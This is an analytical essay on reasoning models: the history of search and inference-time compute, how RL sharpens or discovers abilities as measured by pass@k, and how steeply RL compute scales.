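In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme example of the unevenness these critics had described. It had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open for decades, but it scored 7.78 percent on puzzle games that people could solve. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" but granted that the newest models were "fantastic" at code and agentic tasks. Faisal reported that by December Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and that OpenAI had a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an external force.

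These proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only retrieve stored programs, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store. Chollet can accept this, since he applied that idea to models before o1. The proofs are stronger evidence against Sutskever's claim that models generalize poorly, at least within mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the views of LeCun and Sutton, because a proof doesn't involve the physical world and a computer can check it.

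Software comes closer to Patel's concern, because programmers have to learn how a particular company's code works, and he thought models couldn't pick up that kind of local knowledge efficiently. But a model can read the code at the start of every task, and software tests catch many of its mistakes. The biologist's lab has no such files, so success in software doesn't show whether models can do her job.

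Patel expected critics to keep finding new gaps, and thought they would often be justified. He wrote that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of intelligence had been too narrow. Revising that idea after a failed prediction is sensible, but it helps only if critics say in advance what would satisfy them.

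In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas. Regular people may also find these tasks hard, so a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still meet Chollet's 2024 standard.

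## Whether the ingredients were known and the shift foreseen

The main parts of a reasoning model were all public before OpenAI announced o1 in 2024. Chess programs in the 1970s played better when they searched for longer. By 2022, some language models could write out their reasoning, and researchers had trained one on its own correct solutions.

### Search in board games

In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess computer Belle at Bell Laboratories. Some rival programs tried to recognize patterns and form strategies as people do. Belle relied on brute force, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

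Thompson measured how much deeper search improved Belle's play by having versions of the program play each other. A version that looked three moves ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against one that looked four moves ahead. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a score of 16 to 4 corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Looking one move further takes about 5.5 times as much computation, so each doubling of speed added roughly 100 points. The gains shrank at higher ratings. These results were a scaling curve for inference-time compute, although nobody used that term then.

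DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, combined search with a neural network that had learned Go entirely by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports its rating with and without the search. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. When it played the network's top-ranked move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, the gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the version with search would win a game between the two.

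AlphaGo Zero also used search during training. It simulated 1,600 continuations before choosing each move, and its network was trained to pick the same moves without searching. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

The original AlphaGo was closer to a reasoning model in that it first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through policy-gradient RL, and searched when it played. The reasoning models of 2024 followed roughly the same recipe with tokens in place of moves, although a chain of thought is a much looser kind of search.

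Jones (2021) worked out the exchange rate between training and search. He trained programs like AlphaGo Zero to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, enough to win about 95 percent of games against the weaker program. To reach a given strength, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much computation during play:

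play compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.2)

A program with a thousandth of the training would therefore need about 3,400 times as much search. Once the search has shrunk to a single position, more training can't reduce it further. Jones was surprised by how cleanly training and search could be traded for each other.

He had also found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers saw similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) took one of Jones's trained programs, plotted its strength against the amount of search during play, and accurately extrapolated the curve. In 2024, OpenAI published the same kind of chart for a language model, plotting o1's performance against inference-time compute.

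Search was easy to apply to games, since the rules define every legal move and decide who won. In 2021 it was much less clear what a language model should search through, or how to tell whether a result was good.

### The same ideas in language models

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. This improved the score about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

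Scores rose with more samples up to about 400 per problem, then fell, probably because a larger batch contains more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. This experiment already had written reasoning, an automatic check and extra inference-time compute. But it used the results of that check to train the verifier, not the model that wrote the solutions.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues found that a large model would reason in writing if the prompt contained a few worked examples. With eight examples, the GSM8K score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent without further training. To test whether extra tokens alone would help, they also had models write a row of dots before the answer. The dots didn't help, and neither did reasoning written after the answer.

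Wei and colleagues then read 50 chains of thought that had led a smaller model to the right answer, and found that only two had reached it by coincidence. This is encouraging for RL because it suggests that rewarding correct final answers will mostly reward sound reasoning.

In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning. The model attempted every problem in a training set, and they fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that reached the right answer. They then repeated the process with the improved model's attempts. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint.

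This is close to the RL behind reasoning models. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong attempts drop out of the policy gradient, and the update only makes the correct ones more likely. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out. Their method raised the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 36.6 to 72.5 percent on a test of common sense, about level with a GPT-3 model 30 times larger. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7 percent, up from 3.1.

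The last important result before o1's announcement came a month earlier, in August 2024. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) matched the method of using inference-time compute to the difficulty of each question. This was more than four times as efficient as the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the one a verifier scores highest. With total compute held equal, a small model with extra inference-time compute could also outperform a model 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

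Later work extended these results. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a set of competition problems if it used a good search method. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models and found that no strategy was always best, though the best achievable score kept rising with the compute budget.

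### Why it took until 2024

The parts may have been available in 2022, but nobody announced a reasoning model that year. One explanation is that the base models didn't succeed often enough to give RL anything to reinforce.

There is some direct evidence for this. Zelikman and colleagues tried to start their process with GPT-2, and it couldn't improve even at arithmetic. The results of Wei and colleagues on GSM8K show a similar dependence on size:

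| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | With chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent reasoning that didn't make sense, so they did worse than when they answered directly. DeepSeek had similar trouble with RL. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

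What matters for RL is how often the model succeeds, and size is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a developer samples 16 attempts at a problem, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, there will be at least one success in only 0.16 percent of groups. At 3.1 percent, GPT-J's starting accuracy on GSM8K, the figure is about 40 percent. At 15.6 percent, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME, it is 93 percent. (This assumes all problems are equally hard. A real model solves some of them often and others almost never.)

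As the base model gets weaker, RL therefore takes more compute or effort before it becomes impossible. A developer can compensate by sampling more attempts, starting with easier problems or giving hints. With hints, GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round of training.

Better training data can also make up for size. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their fine-tuning results, without the verifier, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80 percent with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, using a verifier to pick among their answers. Small models evidently had the capacity to solve these problems, but to learn how, they needed problems and solutions written by the much larger GPT-3.5.

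The base model can't be the whole explanation, though. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, could solve more than half of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, a far higher success rate than R1-Zero had on AIME at the start of its RL training. A developer could have run RL on PaLM then.

Harder problems may have been one of the missing ingredients. A model rarely benefits from checking its work or starting again on school mathematics, because the solutions are only a few steps long. GPT-J's solutions usually had the same number of steps as the human ones, and were typically shorter when the number differed. R1-Zero was trained on harder problems, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison only suggests that difficulty mattered.

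The early method was also weaker. Zelikman and colleagues discarded wrong attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. They normally sampled one attempt per problem, and found that sampling more randomly made the results worse because the model reached right answers through bad reasoning. They also had to limit training on GSM8K because it was taking too long.

Brown, however, told Sequoia Capital that the o1 project followed years of research, much of which hadn't worked. His colleague Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at mathematics, and the team had built several specialized systems for it. Then a model trained with the new method, plus "a bunch of fixes and changes", outperformed all of those systems. OpenAI hasn't published the failures, so outsiders can't tell how many would have worked with a better base model.

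Brown also thinks fashion played a part. In the late 2010s, RL researchers were excited about learning from scratch. Many saw AlphaGo's use of human games as an impurity, so they paid little attention to the GPT approach of training on huge amounts of human data. After GPT-3 succeeded without RL, many people lost faith in RL. This would help explain why few researchers tried to combine RL with GPT-style training, but it is one participant's recollection, and the verifier and STaR experiments show that some people were working on related ideas throughout.

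### Forecasts before o1

Researchers can know about all the parts and still not expect them to work together. Some people did expect it, in varying detail.

In July 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They surveyed several techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling, and concluded that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by using somewhat more than ten times as much compute at inference. Larger trades were possible when answers were easy to check. The paper correctly anticipated the use of more inference compute to improve performance, but it didn't predict that RL would teach models to use that compute within a single long chain of thought.

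In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues studied a wider set of improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. These included tools, prompting, selecting among solutions and other techniques that developers apply after the main training run. To compare them, the paper introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. A reader who accepted these results would have expected large improvements after pretraining. But these were mostly one-time gains from particular techniques, and Davidson and colleagues didn't forecast that developers could keep multiplying the compute they used for RL.

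Noam Brown had a more ambitious goal when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote publicly that he wanted to make the methods behind game-playing programs general. He accepted that this might make inference 1,000 times slower and more expensive, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This was more a research plan than a forecast, because he didn't know how to do it.

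The most specific forecast came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He thought GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning productively, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes, and that using millions would be like thinking for months. He suggested that a modest amount of RL might be enough to teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and try different approaches. This is very close to what happened. But Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only that spring, so his essay is weaker evidence that someone with no inside experience could have foreseen o1.

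Other people had reasons to expect no such gain. In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that a model that writes one token at a time drifts away from the correct answer. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. By this argument, longer chains of thought should make models worse.

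OpenAI's researchers had made the same assumption. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models of this kind have "no mechanism to correct their own errors", which is partly why they built a separate verifier. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he hadn't expected such a model to backtrack, because it only predicts the next token. Then he read the new model's chains of thought, in which it identified a mistake, backtracked and looked for another approach.

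The formula treats every mistake as permanent. Yet R1 solved most competition problems even though its chains of thought averaged thousands of tokens. R1 also makes mistakes and then corrects them in its chains of thought, which the formula wouldn't explain even if the error rate per token were very low.

A few people foresaw the direction, but the way it happened was much harder to predict, even for the people who built the models. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to give models the ability to backtrack and correct themselves. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer "at least as a baseline", and it developed these abilities without anyone designing them.

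### From old parts to nothing new

This history gives the skeptic a good argument that o1 was not a fundamental breakthrough. The team looked for a special ingredient that reasoning needed, and it turned out to need none. Training on human examples, RL and longer thinking had already worked together in Go, and Jones had measured the trade-off between training and thinking. Applying these ideas to language took a lot of engineering, but the word "prosaic" was meant to cover such work. On this view, o1 surprised people because so little had to be invented.

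The argument is strong against anyone who claims that o1 contained a new algorithm. It has more trouble showing that nobody discovered anything important.

The list of parts leaves out the ones that failed. Researchers in 2024 could also have pursued tree search over lines of reasoning, or reward models that grade every step. DeepSeek tried both and couldn't make either work well at scale. If the parts had made the result obvious, people who knew the literature would have agreed about what OpenAI had done, but they disagreed even after o1 was out. Some thought it was filtering for correct attempts, as in STaR, others that it was rewarding individual steps, and Chollet thought that o3 was running a guided search like AlphaZero's.

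More importantly, researchers have to test whether a known method works at scale, because they can't tell from its description. Before o1, it was reasonable to think that a next-token predictor couldn't learn to recover from its own mistakes without a separate component to catch them, but that turned out to be wrong.

The idea behind pretraining, predicting the next symbol in a text, was decades old when OpenAI built GPT-3. It became important because researchers found out how far it scaled. Anyone who considers that a fundamental discovery can't dismiss o1 only because its parts were old. A skeptic can consistently deny that either one was fundamental, as Morris does, or accept the first and argue that o1 taught us less, since by 2024 researchers had good reason to expect old methods to improve with more compute. The second position seems stronger to me than dismissing o1 for its old parts,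 because it depends on how much people learned rather than on when someone first wrote down the algorithm.

RL may have taught the model to backtrack, or the model may have already picked up backtracking from human text and rarely used it. In the second case, much of the credit for o1 belongs to pretraining.

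## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If a model solves a problem after RL that it failed before, it may already have been able to solve it, but only once in many attempts, until RL made it reliable. Researchers call this sharpening. Or RL may have given the model a new ability, which they call discovery.

If RL only brings out abilities a model already has, pretraining limits what a reasoning model can do, and RL is a way of getting more out of pretraining. If RL can add new abilities, developers might use it to go well beyond what people have written down, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, and RL has a much stronger claim to be a new paradigm.

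Backtracking, which surprised the o1 team, looks like an existing ability that RL brings out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research finding that base models already backtrack and check their work. But using an existing behavior more often might let a model reach solutions it could never reach before, so most of the research compares which problems a model can solve before and after RL.

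### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 percent.

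Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, and RL turns it into a model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, rises from 2 to 70 percent. The RL model stays at 70 percent no matter how many attempts it gets, but the base model overtakes it after about 60. A crossover like this means that RL made some successes reliable and lost others. If RL had added abilities without losing any, the trained model would still be ahead after many attempts.

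### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in almost every case they tested. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their RL-trained versions. They used six sets of problems, from GSM8K to AIME, and values of k up to 1,024.

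The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

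They also tested whether the base model might have written the RL model's solutions. The base model gave them a high probability, similar to that of its own most typical answers. This test covered only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence that all the RL model's reasoning was already in the base model.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every k. A model of that size could evidently learn abilities that RL alone had not produced.

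*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes RL's loss of solutions to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts at a problem right. If its true success rate is also one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100 percent. More training on the problem can't raise this figure, but it keeps moving probability towards the solutions the model finds most often, and this narrowing spreads to other problems. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

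The total can therefore fall despite real gains. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted gains and losses separately and found that some questions gained a correct solution, but more lost one.

### What a rare success is worth

At large k, a lucky guess can count as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 questions that it got right less than 5 percent of the time, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. The same was true of five out of six such questions on AIME, excluding one unclear case. The crossover also appeared on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably inflates some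 of the AIME scores, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

Some of the improvement from RL is in formatting rather than reasoning. A base model may work out the right answer but present it in a form that the marking software rejects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short RL runs mostly teach formatting and bring out abilities the model already has. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before RL and right afterwards, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

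A more serious problem with pass@k is that it counts successes nobody could use. On their project website, Yue and colleagues discuss four AIME problems that another group's RL model solved within 64 attempts but its base model did not. They kept sampling from the base model, which solved three within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. They take this as evidence of the base model's potential.

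But a user who has no way to check answers can't find the one correct solution among 5,120, and a majority vote would probably choose a wrong answer. Even with a perfect checker, finding a correct answer soon takes too much compute as successes get rarer. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a correct answer takes about 10 billion tokens on average.

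Yue and colleagues accept that the size of the probability matters, because even random typing has some chance of producing a correct proof. This weakens their own conclusion. If a model has an ability only when success is likely enough to be within reach, then RL that makes success a million times more likely has, for practical purposes, created an ability. The sharpening result is the strongest evidence against RL adding abilities when the base model needed only a few dozen attempts, as it often did on these tests.

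### Longer chains and longer training

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, agree that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities when chains of thought are shorter than about 8,000 tokens, the set of training problems is narrow, and the reward is only 0 or 1. Several of the experiments by Yue and colleagues fit this description. An exception, a 14-billion-parameter programming model that could write 32,000 tokens, showed the same crossover.

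Some researchers argue that discovery starts when a model learns to chain skills it already has. Models are often better at checking an answer than at finding one, so RL favors attempts that check and revise several times, as it seems to have done with R1-Zero. Eventually the model writes chains of reasoning that the base model would almost never have produced, even though they use only skills it already had.

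If they are right, longer training on more varied problems should help. The best-known evidence is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project that trained a small model for an unusually long time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

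The gain from long training doesn't seem to have extended to hard mathematics. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, collected high-school competition problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The ProRL model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, did poorly on them with the same number of attempts. The test was severe, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had first removed every problem that a model more than four times the size of the Nemotron model could solve in 16 attempts.

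### Problems the base model never solves

One simple argument is that RL can't teach a model to solve a problem it always fails, because GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument as proof that the base model's latent abilities limit RL.

The argument is correct for a single problem with a fixed reward. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can learn something on an easy problem that lets it solve a hard one. Developers can also change the reward.

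Sun and colleagues did both in the clearest demonstration of discovery so far. They took a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots and invented a programming language for its solutions, so the model couldn't have seen any in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. If all 100 test puzzles got 128 attempts, the model failed 12,800 times, and its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

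The model didn't improve under ordinary GRPO, as the argument predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, which gave the model something to learn from, though it still almost never wrote a complete solution. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose sharply and ended at 100 percent on test puzzles it hadn't trained on.

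It is hard to call this sharpening. But the developers had to guide the model towards the solution with partial credit, and the model learned only one family of puzzles. In other experiments on simulated bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but badly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics, found the same weakness. RL improved accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

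Chen and colleagues looked for new abilities in ordinary mathematics by tracking problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during RL, mostly early in training. Part of this could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model would solve some of these problems if it tried again without RL.

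Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's. This worked because their algorithm penalized wrong attempts directly instead of comparing them with the group's average, which moved probability towards answers the model hadn't tried. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30, but by less than half a percentage point on three other tests.

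RL does more to extend a model's abilities when it is combined with a little outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the problems at the edge of what a model could solve, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL to a larger set. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result isn't evidence that RL adds abilities unaided. But it suggests that a developer who can get a model past its first few failures may not need many worked solutions.

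### How sharpening can become discovery

On long tasks, the distinction between sharpening and discovery becomes less clear. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is only 0.1 percent. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model solves the long problem 36 percent of the time. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now often solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

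This example assumes that a model can combine steps it learned separately in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested a similar assumption. It trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem needs the answer to the first, then gave them chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 percent.

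*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with a structure they hadn't practiced. In *OMEGA*, by contrast, models became good at finding greatest common divisors and roots of polynomials, but they did no better on problems that needed both skills. Models seem to combine skills best when their training includes some practice at combining them.

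If this account is right, RL should most help agents, which use tools over many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the RL model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the gap widened as the number of attempts grew.

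Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL meaningfully teaches agents new capabilities, but their evidence is thin. The RL model solved five questions that the comparison model missed and missed one that the comparison model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Two searches are also far too few to show the effect of a long chain of searches.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that RL lets models complete much longer tasks that they couldn't do before "with any amount of test-time compute", such as many of those used by METR, an organization that measures how long a software task AI can complete. It adds that RL does this largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

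"Any amount" is too strong if taken literally, and Epoch AI didn't sample base models to test it. But the arithmetic supports a practical version of the claim. If a task takes 200 steps and a model can't correct mistakes, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts when it has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, and 13 percent of the time when that chance is 99 percent. Real agents can correct some mistakes, which helps both models, and RL also trains them to do it. No company would pay for a billion attempts at a day's programming, so for long tasks, RL gives users an ability that extra sampling could not.

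### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and little RL by the standards of 2026. Chen and colleagues' training run used about 1.1 million attempts of at most 3,072 tokens each. R1-Zero's training run, almost two years ago, used nearly five times as many attempts, and each could be more than ten times as long.

The largest test is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that RL first discovers and then sharpens. The model scored 89.1 percent on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model with about a tenth of the parameters scored 71.7 percent after 5,200 steps. RL evidently achieves more when it starts from a stronger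 base model.

Yue and colleagues did not see this early rise in pass@1024 in smaller models, but they had said that scale might change their result. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from new abilities, because the base model rarely reasoned step by step, and early training also taught it to write longer answers and finish them properly. Tang and colleagues describe the newly reached abilities as "dormant", which suggests that pretraining had already put them there.

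Nobody outside the companies can run the comparison on the leading commercial models, because it requires access to the base model. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the finished systems can find results no person had found, but not whether this ability comes from pretraining, RL or the hours of computation spent on each problem.

The experiments show fairly firmly that, in small models, ordinary RL on short mathematics problems mostly makes the model reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. RL probably depends on the base model at the frontier too, since it still needs something to reward. But it can probably take a model beyond its base. It has already done so in small experiments with partial credit or carefully chosen problems, and Epoch AI reports that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL to domains beyond mathematics and code. On long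 tasks, just making each step more reliable would be enough to produce abilities that no practical amount of sampling could get from the base model.

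## How far and how steeply each axis scales

RL may be able to take a model well beyond its base, but the cost of training could limit how far it scales. RL compute started from almost nothing, so early increases were cheap. In October 2025, Ord calculated that this cheap period was nearly over. He argued that once RL compute matched pretraining compute, further increases would cost too much for what they added, which would make the 2024 shift mostly a one-time jump.

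### Reading the slopes

The two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement have no numbers on their compute axes, but Ord could see that each axis covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, inference-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, and RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added 30 points for inference and 16.5 points for RL.

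At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 3.6 tenfold increases (60/16.5), or a factor of roughly 4,000. Ord rounded the RL slope to half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. The estimates differ so much because the slope is in an exponent, so a small error in reading the chart becomes a large error in estimated compute.

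A chart from o3's launch supports the higher figure. Over the RL training of o1 and o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 percent across four tenfold increases in training compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

Ord's rule of thumb is that scaling RL tenfold improves performance about as much as scaling inference threefold. He checked this against later models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science, which would fit the rule if OpenAI had increased RL tenfold again.

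Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he then estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching one of those steps would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

The exchange rate is the weakest part of the calculation. In Jones's results for Hex, it takes about 250 times more inference to match 100 times more training, and squaring that gives about 60,000 times more RL instead of a million. A rate measured on a board game also may not hold for language models. But even 60,000 times is far too large an increase for a company that already spends heavily on RL.

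### Why RL was cheap at first

If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses r, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1 + r to 1 + 10r.

| RL compute at the start, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

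If the slope stays the same, every row gives the same improvement. In the first row, a company spends 9 percent more on training and gets a model that performs as well as the old one would with three times as many tokens per query. That is a very good deal for a company with millions of users. In the third row, it pays 5.5 times as much for the same improvement.

Ord estimated that companies had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. He calculated that another millionfold increase from Grok 4 would require xAI to replace each of the 200,000 processors in its data center with five new data centers and use five years of the world's electricity. He expected the leading companies to get one more tenfold increase cheaply.

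But when the two stages use equal compute, multiplying pretraining by ten also raises the total 5.5 times. By Ord's estimates, that would help as much as about 30 times more inference, while ten times more RL would help only as much as three times more. A company that trusted these estimates would go back to scaling pretraining and let RL grow along with it. RL would still be an axis of scaling, but its compute would grow only as fast as the company's total compute budget.

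### The split between RL and longer thinking

RL makes a model perform better at a given answer length and teaches it to use much longer chains of thought. Ord found that longer thinking accounted for most of the gain in early reasoning models.

He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumed was its base, an updated Sonnet 3.5. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different numbers of tokens and read off its score at the length the base model used. He counted the gap between that score and the base model's as the direct benefit of RL, and credited the rest of the improvement to chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

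| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Simply switching off the reasoning would have overstated the direct benefit, because even then the model writes about twice as much as its base.

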